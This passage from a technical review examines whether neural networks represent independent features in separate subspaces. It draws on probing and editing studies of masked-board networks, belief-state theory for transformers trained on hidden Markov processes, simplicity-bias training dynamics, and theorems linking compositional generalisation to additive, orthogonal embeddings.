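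*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how an edit along a single direction can do this. Suppose that an activation's first coordinate is −1 for object A and +1 for object B, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate can change the output, but is always 0 before the edit. Replacing A's component along (1, 1) with B's moves A's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output may change to B's token, even though the network normally uses neither coordinate to tell the objects apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common such cases are in practice.

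This is a reason to be cautious about the single-axis edits on the boards, but probably not to reject them. The axes came from classifiers trained on natural activations, and giving weight to a coordinate that never varies doesn't help a classifier tell those activations apart. A search for the direction that changes the output most would be more likely to find a dormant pathway. The unit swaps and the prototype control also support the same conclusion about membership.

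### Object and position in the same activation

The second feature tested was a token's relative position, meaning which of its object's nine cells it occupies. The network has to compute this too, because the position vector gives only the token's place on the board. A probe could read a masked token's relative position from the second block's MLP input onward, except in the last attention update. This exception is consistent with the last attention layer supplying mainly the object, while the relative position is already in the residual stream. Editing relative position had strong effects at the output of the second block and at the input to the last MLP.

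Ferry and colleagues chose the input to the last MLP for their factorisation test, since edits to either feature changed the output there. They used held-out-context probing in both directions:

| Feature the probe reads | Left out of the probe's training | Accuracy on what was left out | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object membership (10 objects) | One relative position | 100% | 10% |
| Relative position (9 cells) | One object | Above 80% | 11% |

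Both probes did far better on the held-out value than they would have if the network gave each of the 90 combinations of object and cell an unrelated vector, in which case they would have scored close to chance. A probe trained without tokens from the top left of any object could still identify which object such a token belonged to. The position code was less uniform, since a probe trained on nine objects placed up to a fifth of the tenth object's tokens in the wrong cell.

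The asymmetry does not come from a shortage of training contexts. The position probe learned from nine objects, while the membership probe learned from only eight positions. One possible explanation is that membership is simply the stronger signal. This can be shown with two features *a* and *b*, each either +1 or −1, and a code that represents them with different strengths and also contains their product:

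activation = (2*a*, 0.9*b*, *ab*)

A maximum-margin probe for *a*, trained at *b* = +1, weights the first and third numbers in the ratio 2 to 1. At *b* = −1 its score is 4*a* − *a* = 3*a*, which has the right sign, so the probe transfers perfectly. A probe for *b*, trained at *a* = +1, weights the second and third numbers in the ratio 0.9 to 1. At *a* = −1 its score is 0.81*b* − *b* = −0.19*b*, which always has the wrong sign. Both probes are subject to the same interaction term, so perfect transfer for membership on the boards does not rule out an interaction, and weaker transfer for position does not mean that only position depends on context.

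The shortfall may have other explanations. A position probe that makes mistakes on familiar objects will also make them on a new one, so part of the shortfall may not be due to poor transfer. The network may also locate a gap within its object by matching the visible tokens to that object's known pattern, and the result may still carry some information about the object. Earlier layers may also have begun to combine the two features into a token. A functional ANOVA at this stage would measure the interaction, and comparing it across stages would show whether it grows towards the output.

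The test also does not show how the network would handle a new combination of object and cell. The researchers withheld combinations only from the probes, and the network had seen all 90 during training. They suggest that factorisation helps explain why the network can restore boards it has not seen, but those boards are new in their background, placement and masking, and contain the same ten objects. A joint code for object and cell could also handle them. The dataset could not fairly test new combinations in any case, because the tokens in each object are random. A network that had never seen the centre of object A could not infer it from the other eight tokens.

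### How far the result extends

Ferry and colleagues describe their work on factorisation as a qualitative case study. It covers one pair of features at one of the twelve points they recorded. Measuring the overlap of the two subspaces, or repeating the test on pairs such as background and object, would show whether the network represents features separately in general or only in this case.

Another limitation is that the network received board position separately. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, board position therefore took up none of the residual stream's 64 dimensions, and no layer could mix it with other information before a later layer used it. This did not build in the separation being tested, because the network still had to write relative position into the same stream as object membership.

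There is evidence that this kind of design changes what a network learns. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained small transformers to fill in masked words. One of them kept position in a separate stream that the layers could update. The first two principal components accounted for 94% of the variance in its position embeddings, compared with 23% in a model that added position to the word embeddings as usual. The usual design also lost most of its information about document structure by the final layer, where the model had to predict the missing word. The amount of interference a network has to overcome therefore depends partly on its architecture, and the board network had less than usual.

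Something like object membership also appears in large vision transformers, though less reliably. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two patches of a photograph belonged to the same object. On DINOv2-Large, which learned by matching its representations of different views of the same image, the best probe was right 90% of the time, compared with 73% for always answering "different". On MAE, which learned to fill in masked parts of images, the probe reached only 76%. MAE's training is the closest to that of the board networks, so one cannot assume that learning to fill in gaps leads a network to represent objects.

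A possible reason is that filling a gap on a board depends more on identifying objects than filling a gap in an image does. A missing patch of sky or fur usually resembles the patches around it, so a network can often guess it well from local texture. The tokens next to a gap on a board are useful mainly because they help identify the object.

The signal in large models also weakens with distance. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), a probe on DINOv3 gave the closest pairs of patches from the same object an average probability of 0.69 of belonging together. This fell to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. In MAE the signal was again close to chance. An object on the boards is only three tokens wide, so perfect transfer across its nine cells does not show that a membership code would stay uniform across a large object.

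### A network with a vocabulary

Probes and swaps require researchers to guess in advance which features a network might represent. In a second model, Ferry and colleagues tried to make the features easier to find by passing information about the board through a sequence of discrete "words". An inference network first fills in a masked board as before. A second network then turns its final activations into a sentence of 16 words from a vocabulary of 128. The inference network starts again from a completely masked board and has to reconstruct the original from the sentence alone. The words have no meaning at the start of training, and the two networks train together with a penalty for using many words.

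After training, the researchers compared the sentences for boards that shared a feature. In most cases, these sentences all contained the same word. For backgrounds and objects, the word also tended to appear in the same position.

They then tested whether a change of words had the same meaning in different contexts. They represented each sentence as a grid of zeros and ones that recorded which word stood at each place, so that they could subtract one sentence from another. For two boards that differed only in background, the difference gives an edit:

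edit = sentence(background 2, object 3, place 2) − sentence(background 1, object 3, place 2)

The next step was to add this edit to the sentence for a board with another object in another place:

sentence(background 1, object 1, place 4) + edit

If the language represents background independently, the inference network should draw background 2 without changing the object or its place. In 500 random trials that changed the background, the object or its place, the network generally reconstructed the intended board with few errors. The researchers also composed sentences from scratch by combining the average patterns for a chosen background, object and place. The network correctly drew most of the more than 4,000 target boards, even though about 15% of the words differed from those the model would have chosen.

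In one respect this is better evidence of independence than the probe test, because it changes one feature and checks the whole output. Background, object and place can also combine freely, whereas object and cell together determine an arbitrary token. But the result comes from a different network with different features, and the training may have favoured it, since discrete words and a penalty on their number both encourage a compact code. The code need not be factorised, though, because two words from a vocabulary of 128 can form 16,384 sequences, enough to give every board with one object its own code.

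*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) later applied a similar bottleneck to large language models. One language model describes an activation in ordinary English, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which it then used as the rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. Because the researchers changed several related words together in a single description, the experiment did not test whether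 one word has the same effect in every context.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested compositional structure more directly by combining activations as in a word analogy and having the model describe the result. The descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. For "king" minus "man" plus "woman", that would mean naming "queen" without mentioning "man".

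## Why would next-token training give each independent factor its own subspace?

The masked-board networks kept object membership and relative position largely separate, but Ferry and colleagues had no theory that predicted this separation or the number of dimensions each feature should occupy. Shai and colleagues (ICML 2026) derived such predictions from the process that generates the training data. The predictions depend on whether a network can update its information about each hidden factor separately, without tracking how the factors are correlated.

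### What a network needs to know to predict the next token

A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its state. Shai and colleagues used one called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.2.

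An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state, but can work out how probable each one is. Before any symbol arrives, each state has probability 1/3. If the first symbol matches state 1, the probabilities become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the same symbol comes again, the probability of state 1 rises to about 0.73. These three probabilities summarise everything in the past that helps predict the future, so two histories that lead to the same probabilities also lead to the same predictions.

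Shai and colleagues call this summary the predictive vector. To compute it, they start from an initial vector *η*<sub>0</sub> and multiply it by one matrix for each observed token:

*η* = *η*<sub>0</sub> *T*<sup>(x₁)</sup> *T*<sup>(x₂)</sup> … *T*<sup>(xₗ)</sup> / *Z*

In a hidden Markov model, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *T*<sup>(x)</sup> is the probability that a process in state *i* moves to state *j* and emits *x*. Dividing by *Z* makes the predictive vector's entries add up to 1, so the vector is a probability distribution over the hidden states, which researchers call a belief. A belief over *d* states varies in only *d* − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. The formula also covers more general processes whose predictive vectors are not lists of probabilities.

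There is evidence that transformers compute such vectors. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on data from hidden Markov models and found that the belief could be read from the residual stream with a linear map. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that transformers carry out a parallel, partial version of the exact update, within the limits of their architecture.

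### Two beliefs or one joint belief

Now suppose that two processes run side by side, each with two hidden states. After some context, the belief about the first is (0.8, 0.2) and the belief about the second is (0.3, 0.7). If the two states are independent given the context, the probabilities of the four possible pairs are the products:

(0.8, 0.2) ⊗ (0.3, 0.7) = (0.24, 0.56, 0.06, 0.14)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The four products contain no more information than the two numbers 0.8 and 0.3, and addition recovers both, since 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.8 and 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3.

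A network could represent either the joint belief or the two separate ones. If the first probabilities in the separate beliefs are *p* and *q*, the joint belief is

(*pq*, *p*(1 − *q*), (1 − *p*)*q*, (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Its entries depend on *p*, *q* and the product *pq*, so it varies in three dimensions, while the factored form varies in only two. The contrast is the same as that between the codes (*a*, *b*, *ab*) and (*a*, *b*). For *N* factors whose predictive vectors have *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>N</sub> entries, the two forms need

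joint: *d*<sub>1</sub> × *d*<sub>2</sub> × … × *d*<sub>N</sub> − 1 dimensions

factored: (*d*<sub>1</sub> − 1) + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − 1) + … + (*d*<sub>N</sub> − 1) dimensions

The factored form does not always suffice. Suppose that the hidden states are two fair coins, and that the token shows only whether they match. If they do, the belief over the four pairs is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). Each coin on its own is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so the factored form stores (0.5, 0.5) twice. Multiplying these gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), in which the match has disappeared. Shai and colleagues measure the loss by the total correlation, which is the relative entropy between the joint belief and the product of its parts:

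0.5 log₂(0.5 / 0.25) + 0.5 log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit

This is a bit of information about the hidden states. It affects prediction to the extent that later tokens depend on whether the coins match.

The coins themselves are independent, and only the observation links them. Independence in the world is therefore not enough to make factoring lossless. The condition is that the matrix for every token splits into one matrix per factor:

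*T*<sup>(x)</sup> = *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>(x)</sup> ⊗ *T*<sub>2</sub><sup>(x)</sup> ⊗ … ⊗ *T*<sub>N</sub><sup>(x)</sup>

Each token then updates each belief through that factor's own matrix, whatever the other beliefs are, because

(*η*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *η*<sub>2</sub>)(*T*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *T*<sub>2</sub>) = (*η*<sub>1</sub>*T*<sub>1</sub>) ⊗ (*η*<sub>2</sub>*T*<sub>2</sub>)

A belief that starts as a product therefore remains one after any number of tokens. Shai and colleagues call such a generator conditionally independent. They prove that a linear map can convert joint beliefs about its factors into the factored form, with the factors in orthogonal subspaces, without losing information.

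The theorem shows that the factored form is sufficient for some data, but not that training will produce it. Shai and colleagues' factored world hypothesis is that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored representations, meaning that they tend to learn them even when a representation with more dimensions would be more faithful to the data.

### Five hidden factors behind 433 tokens

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from five independent factors, three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk. Bloch Walk is a process with four symbols that no finite set of hidden states can reproduce, although a predictive vector with three entries can track it. At each step, the five symbols together determined a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence token brings the vocabulary to 433. The tokens were arbitrary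 integers, so nothing in the input showed which tokens shared a symbol.

The joint form of these beliefs varies in 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored form in 5 × 2 = 10. Because the variance in the joint form is not spread evenly, 135 dimensions explain 95% of it, while the factored form needs all ten. The main model had four layers, 120-dimensional activations and contexts of eight tokens. Explaining 95% of the variance in its activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 by the end.

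A model with 120 dimensions can't fit the 135 that the joint form needs, so this result alone can't show a preference for the factored form. The models with 480-dimensional activations matter more, because they had ample room for the joint form and still behaved in much the same way. Models with contexts of 33 and 101 tokens also behaved similarly.

Linear regression recovered all five beliefs from the activations, but it could have done so from a joint representation too. Varying one factor at a time was more informative, because it gave a subspace for each factor. The dimensions of these five subspaces added up to 14, compared with 12 for the pooled data, so the factors still shared a little space. Overlap between pairs of factors fell sharply during training, but only for each factor's two leading directions. The two Bloch Walk factors took up four dimensions each instead of the predicted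 two, which accounts for the whole difference between 14 and the theoretical 10.

The separation was already visible in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Each of the 432 tokens stood for a combination of symbols from five alphabets, but the tokens were presented as unrelated integers, so the model could learn this structure only from their order. After training, the embeddings varied appreciably in only about 12 dimensions, and different groups of these dimensions sorted the tokens by their symbols for different factors. Separate codes for the symbols would need 12 dimensions, with two for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol alphabet.

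All of this evidence comes from measuring activations and weights. Shai and colleagues did not edit one factor's subspace to test whether only that factor's predictions would change.

### Factors that depend on one another, and other architectures

Factors can be conditionally independent even when they influence one another. In a second experiment, the five factors formed a chain, in which the symbol from one factor determined which of several sets of transition probabilities the next one followed. The hidden states could then be correlated across the data. But an observer who knows which symbols make up the token also knows which set applied, and can update the belief about each factor separately. The condition on the matrices therefore still holds, and explaining 95% of the variance in the trained model again took only ten dimensions.

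The evidence for separate subspaces is weaker here because the vary-one analysis does not suit a chain. The researchers reported the dimension count and recovered all five beliefs by regression, but they did not report how much the subspaces overlap. A chain whose links depended on the hidden states instead of the visible symbols would generally break the condition.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward, also learned something close to the factored form. In a plain recurrent network with 32 dimensions, ten dimensions explained about 95% of the variance, while a network with 64 dimensions needed 16 to explain as much. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain, needed more than ten even at 32. A recurrent network with 256 dimensions had room for the joint form but still came much closer to the factored prediction.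 The effect therefore does not require attention, although transformers showed it more sharply.

### Why the output layer favours separate terms

Part of the reason that a network with room for 242 dimensions used about 11 may lie in the way it turns activations into probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. When the five factors are independent given the context,

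log *P*(token) = log *P*(symbol 1) + … + log *P*(symbol 5)

The ideal scores are thus a sum of five terms, one for each factor. Three of the five factors have three symbols, and each contributes two free differences between scores. The other two have four symbols, and each contributes three. Across all contexts, the ideal scores therefore vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. Ignoring the final normalisation, the last activations need no more than 12 dimensions either.

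Shai and colleagues took their main measurements at the output of the last block, just before this step. In their generators, each factor's predictive vector also corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of its next symbol, so at that point it is hard to distinguish tracking a hidden state from preparing the next prediction. The low dimension there may reflect what the output requires as much as any preference for factored beliefs.

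Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, developed a more general argument from the training objective. In their model of language, every next token expresses a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as male or female. The context settles some of the concepts and leaves the others open. In terms of the context vectors *λ*(*x*) and word vectors *γ*(*y*) from Park and colleagues' argument, the log of the odds between two words is

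log [*P*(king) / *P*(queen)] = *λ*(*x*) · (*γ*(king) − *γ*(queen))

Suppose the odds of male to female are the same for rulers as for people in general, in every context that leaves gender open. Then *γ*(king) − *γ*(queen) and *γ*(man) − *γ*(woman) must have the same dot product with every such context vector. The two differences are therefore equal within the span of these context vectors, so a single direction represents gender for both pairs. Independent concepts satisfy this condition on the odds.

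Matching odds in every context is a strict condition, so Jiang and colleagues also studied gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error. When the context shows that a person is female, the probability of "king" should be close to zero, which requires the scores to move far apart. In a simplified version of this part of the training problem, they proved that gradient descent turns all the difference vectors for a concept towards the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between these vectors in the output layer was between 0.972 and 0.997.

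The alignment was weaker in LLaMA-2, but difference vectors for the same concept were still more similar than those for different concepts, which were nearly orthogonal. In the simulations, even concepts that depended on one another could end up nearly orthogonal, so orthogonal directions do not prove that two concepts are independent in the data.

This account assumes that training can freely set the vector for each context, so it concerns the output and does not explain how earlier layers compute that vector. Jiang and colleagues also point out that its conditions for orthogonality can fail in real models, for example because a token may not reveal the value of every concept.

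### Adding noise to make factoring costly

Shai and colleagues next tested whether transformers would factor their representations even when this loses information. They took the five independent factors and, with probability *ε*, replaced each token with a random one. They tested eight values of *ε* from 0 to 0.5.

Noise links the factors because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine. Suppose that the beliefs about two factors both start at (0.5, 0.5), and that a genuine token would move both to (0.9, 0.1). If the token is equally likely to be genuine or noise, the new belief is an even mixture of the two cases:

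½ (0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01) + ½ (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) = (0.53, 0.17, 0.17, 0.13)

The belief about each factor on its own is now (0.7, 0.3), but the product of two such beliefs is (0.49, 0.21, 0.21, 0.09). The factors have become correlated, and the factored form can't represent that correlation. Evidence that the first factor is in state 1 makes it more likely that the token was genuine, and therefore that the second is in state 1 too.

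At every noise level, the number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variance fell to about ten within the first few hundred training steps. With *ε* up to 0.05, that number stayed close to the noise-free result for the rest of training. With *ε* at 0.1 or more, the activations later spread into more dimensions as the model's error continued to fall. Even with *ε* at 0.5, the final distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

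Shai and colleagues conclude that the factored solution is an attractor, which models find quickly and leave only under sustained pressure to predict better. They see this as evidence that the architecture is biased towards factoring.

### A bias towards factors, or towards few dimensions?

A simpler explanation is that gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first. In the example with two factors, the correlation that factoring discards accounts for only about 0.025 bits, even though the token has a 50% chance of being noise. A network that learned the separate factors first and the correlation later would pass through a ten-dimensional stage even if it had no preference for factoring. Its predictions at that stage would be suboptimal, as any network's are early in training.

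The published noise results can't rule this out, because they show how many dimensions the activations occupied but not which ones. Shai and colleagues did not report each factor's subspace in these runs, so we can only infer that the ten dimensions were the factored ones. In the noise-free experiment, the activations first dropped to fewer dimensions than the factored form requires, then rose to that number, as we would expect if the network learns a few directions at a time.

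Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain how such a pattern can arise. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, the weights grow exponentially along each direction that links inputs to outputs, and they grow faster where the correlation is stronger. If all the weights start at 0.001 and one direction has twice the correlation of another, the weights along the weaker direction are still only about 0.03 when those along the stronger one reach 1. For a while, the network behaves like a smaller one that has learned a single direction. Its error levels off until the weights along the next direction have grown enough to reduce it further. In simple attention models, the corresponding steps add attention heads one by one.

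If the separate factors are the strong directions and their correlations are the weak ones, this theory also predicts that learning will pause at the factored stage. But it does not fit the experiment exactly. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that stepwise learning depends on the initial weights and the data, and that the same architectures can learn smoothly. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained started with activations spread over about 100 dimensions, which is far from the theory's starting point of near-zero weights.

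In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) help to close this gap by examining the change in the weights from their initial values. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. They proved that, in a simplified transformer with small initial weights, the rank of this change increases by at most one at a time. They also found that the rank increased gradually in vision and language transformers that did not meet those assumptions.

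A low-rank change can make the activations seem to have collapsed, even if the random variation from the start of training is still there. Suppose the activations have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, and training raises the variance in ten of them to 200. Those ten now account for 96% of the total variance, although the other ninety have not changed.

Other theoretical work finds a bias towards low rank even without hidden factors in the data. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that when a deep nonlinear network starts from small weights, a single direction tends to dominate in its deeper layers as it begins to learn. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) reports that when a deep linear network learns a target of rank *r*, only 2*r* singular values and vectors of each weight matrix change, even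 without weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. Shai and colleagues did not use weight decay either, so its absence does not count against the simpler explanation.

Language models show a similar order of learning. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a text dataset that preserved only the interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. Their transformers stopped improving on interactions among few tokens while they were still learning those among many. Barez and colleagues describe the same tendency in language models, which match the frequencies of short token sequences early in training and fit more complex structure later. These studies are only analogous to the noise experiment, because they counted interacting tokens rather than interacting hidden factors. *Position* (2026),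 a paper that argues for more research on training dynamics, adds that the bias might lie partly in the data, because networks may learn frequent patterns first and the frequent patterns in natural data may happen to be simple.

The closest parallel to the noise experiment is in *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026). In one experiment, small transformers learned to sort descriptions such as "dark red, small circle" into eight categories, each combining one of two colours with one of four shapes. Early in training, the similarity between two inputs in the last layer depended on how many attributes they shared. Later, the eight categories moved towards being equally far apart, so that a red circle was no closer to a red square than to a blue star.

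These two arrangements correspond to the factored and joint forms. A sum of separate colour and shape vectors varies in 1 + 3 = 4 dimensions, while eight equidistant points need 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. Zhao and colleagues compared the similarities themselves, so their result shows that the arrangement that came first was factored, not just low-dimensional. The match was strongest in the larger models, so limited capacity was not the cause.

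The same sequence appeared in a model without attention or depth, which only summed the input token vectors and scaled the result to a fixed length. Zhao and colleagues proved that the first step of gradient descent in this model already favours the arrangement by shared attributes. The cause therefore seems to be gradient descent and the tokens that different inputs share, rather than anything specific to transformers. However, their models went through the same 800 examples thousands of times, which is not how developers usually train language models.

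The later expansion in the noise experiment is also ambiguous. In the colour and shape experiment, the networks left the factored arrangement even though it was enough to tell all eight categories apart. Noise also changes the scores the output layer has to produce. Suppose two factors each emit symbol 0 with probability 0.9, independently of each other. Without noise, 0 is nine times as likely as 1 for the first factor, whatever the second emits. If noise replaces the original token with a random one of the four 20% of the time, the ratio becomes 5.7 when the second symbol is 0 and 2.1 when it is 1. The ideal scores are then no longer a sum of separate terms for each factor, even if the network's beliefs about the hidden states are uncorrelated. Some of the extra dimensions at the last block may help produce these scores instead of tracking correlated beliefs.

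A collapse followed by an expansion can also be explained without assuming hidden factors. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed the language models OLMo and Pythia through training. The effective number of dimensions fell quickly, then grew two- or threefold, and later shrank again. Using simple models, the researchers traced these phases to the training objective, the uneven frequencies of tokens, and the fact that activations have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

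The two explanations make different predictions when a combination of features matters more than one of the features alone. Suppose three outputs of a network should equal *a*, 0.6*ab* and 0.3*b*, where *a* and *b* are independent and each is either +1 or −1. A linear network that receives *a*, *b* and *ab* as inputs will learn *a* first, then *ab*, then *b*, because gradient descent learns stronger correlations first. A bias towards factoring would instead favour *b* over *ab*. The noise experiment doesn't include such a case, because its separate factors carry most of the useful information. On data like that experiment's, networks do learn the factors first, but gradient descent's general bias towards stronger correlations explains this at least as well as a special preference for factors does.

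### From small generators to language

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested one part of the theory on more realistic data. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, write ordinary text while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. Each direction stood for one value of a planted hidden variable, which kept its current value with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text.

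Each token depended only on the visible text and the current value of the planted variable, so Jerpelea could calculate the exact belief of an ideal observer who knew the teacher model and the ring. A linear probe on the new model's activations explained 49% of the variance in this belief. The probe picked the correct value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

Much of this success did not depend on learning how the variable moved. Jerpelea trained a control model on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven values with equal probability. On the ring text, the control's activations still explained 41% of the variance, since each stretch of text contains clues to the current value. The main model's advantage disappeared on the part of each document before the variable first changed, where having learned the ring can't help. This suggests that the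 advantage came from learning the transitions.

The average activations for the eight values also reflected the ring. Jerpelea looked for a plane in which the averages formed a circle, using only text from before the first change so that traces of a previous value could not create the pattern. The true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible circular orders, but it did not stand out in the control models. The circle accounted for 38% of the variance between the averages, so they differed mostly in other ways.

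Jerpelea presents the result as support for Shai and colleagues' theory in a more realistic setting. The result does support the claim that transformers track beliefs about hidden variables, at least approximately. But Jerpelea planted only one variable, so the experiment can't show whether a network would keep two in separate subspaces. Jerpelea leaves experiments with several planted variables to future work, along with interventions to test whether the model uses the ring.

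The extension to frontier models is a conjecture, though Shai and colleagues call it plausible. They argue that a model trained on a vast range of text would face extreme pressure to factor. Representing twenty hidden variables with three values each would take about 3.5 billion dimensions in joint form and 40 in factored form, while the largest residual streams have tens of thousands.

This shows that a large model can't represent everything jointly, but not that it must factor. Every token in the experiments splits exactly into one symbol per factor, whereas a word in natural text may depend on topic, grammar and the writer's intentions at once. Such a word can make beliefs about these variables correlated even if the variables are independent, like the token that shows whether two coins match. A network could also save space by representing a few important combinations jointly and ignoring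 the distinctions that contribute least to its predictions.

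## Does handling new combinations require factorised representations, and are they enough?

Factorising features saves a network dimensions and can also help it handle new combinations, since the world contains far more combinations of features than any training set. A network that has seen red stars and blue circles should still recognise a blue star, and separate codes for colour and shape are an obvious way to do this. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that such codes are necessary under certain conditions, but other work shows that they are often not enough.

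### Three requirements on a classifier

Take *k* features with *n* values each, which gives *n*<sup>k</sup> combinations. A fixed encoder turns an image of each combination into a vector, called an embedding, and a linear classifier for each feature reads its value from the embedding. The classifiers train on only some of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, there is a region of the space where the classifiers together output that combination.
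- Transferability: whichever permitted set of combinations the classifiers train on, they classify all the combinations correctly.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give every input the same probabilities.

The theorem covers features with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. This training converges to a maximum-margin classifier. For *k* features, the permitted training sets are either all sets of 2<sup>k−1</sup> + 1 combinations, just over half the total, or all sets made of one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in a single feature. With two features, both rules permit any three of the four combinations.

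Suppose the classifiers train on a red star, a red circle and a blue star. The blue star is the only blue example, so the colour classifier places it exactly on the margin, with a score of −1 (the red side's margin is at +1). Each of the four combinations becomes the only example of its colour when the other object of that colour is left out, so each lies on the margin in one of the training sets. By stability, the classifier is the same whichever combination is left out. Every red object therefore scores exactly +1 for colour and every blue object −1, whatever its shape. Likewise, every star scores +1 for shape and every circle −1.

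The weights of a maximum-margin classifier are parallel to the shortest line between the two classes. When the blue star is the only blue example, this line runs from the blue star to some point on the segment between the two red objects. When the red star is the only red example, the line runs from some point on the segment between the two blue objects to the red star. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the two lines have the same length and direction and change the shape score by the same amount. This change can't be positive, because the first line starts at a star, where the shape score is highest, and it can't be negative, because the second line ends at a star. It must therefore be zero, so both lines run from the blue star to the red star.

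The same argument applies to the circles, so changing blue to red always adds the same vector. Every embedding is therefore the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

The vector that changes blue to red is parallel to the colour classifier's weights. Changing the shape does not affect the colour score, so the vector that changes circle to star must be perpendicular to the blue-to-red vector. The proof for more features follows the same steps.

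The table applies the requirements to codes for two features *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1. It shows the worst-case score for the combination left out of training. Combinations in the training set score at least 1, and a negative score is an error.

| Code | Score for the left-out combination | Transferability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *b*) | 1 | yes | yes |
| (*a*, *b*, 0.5*ab*) | 0.33 | yes | no |
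| (*a*, *b*, *ab*) | −0.33 | no | no |
| *a* and *b* on lines 75° apart | 0.48 | yes | no |
| *a* and *b* on lines 10° apart | −0.97 | no | no |

Classifiers make errors on new combinations when the product term is strong or the angle between the features is small. With a weaker product term or an angle of 75 degrees, they get every combination right but are less confident about the one they have not seen. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends heavily on stability. Without the stability requirement, classifiers can answer correctly even if the representation is not exactly additive or orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. They defend it by arguing that, without it, decision boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to the data and change completely with the training set.

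One could also question the theorem's restriction to linear classifiers. Uselis and colleagues count any nonlinear layers before the final linear one as part of the encoder, so the theorem constrains only the representation passed to that linear layer. Earlier layers could still store combinations jointly.

### How many dimensions the combinations need

Divisibility alone requires an embedding with at least *k* dimensions to classify *k* features, however many values each feature has. For example, three features with two values each have eight combinations and three decision boundaries. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. *k* dimensions are enough, because each feature can have its own axis, with its values arranged along it in order.

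A stricter requirement is that the classifier for "red" must give one fixed score to everything red and another to everything else. The classifiers for all other values must use the same two scores. The embedding then needs at least 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions for *k* features with *n* values each. With ten features and ten values each, this raises the minimum from 10 to 91.

The choice of loss affects how close training comes to the lower figure. When Uselis and colleagues optimised embeddings and classifiers together, the embeddings needed about *k* dimensions with a loss that compared all the values of a feature, but often about 2*k* with one that treated each value as a separate yes-or-no question.

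### How additive are the embeddings of vision models?

Uselis and colleagues examined nearly 30 pretrained vision models, mainly from three families. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. Each of the three main datasets varies between four and seven features, such as shape, size and position, and contains one image for every combination of their values.

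The researchers estimated a main effect for each feature value, as in a functional ANOVA. The sum of these effects typically explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a randomly initialised network. The remaining variance comes from interactions between features, because there is only one image per combination.

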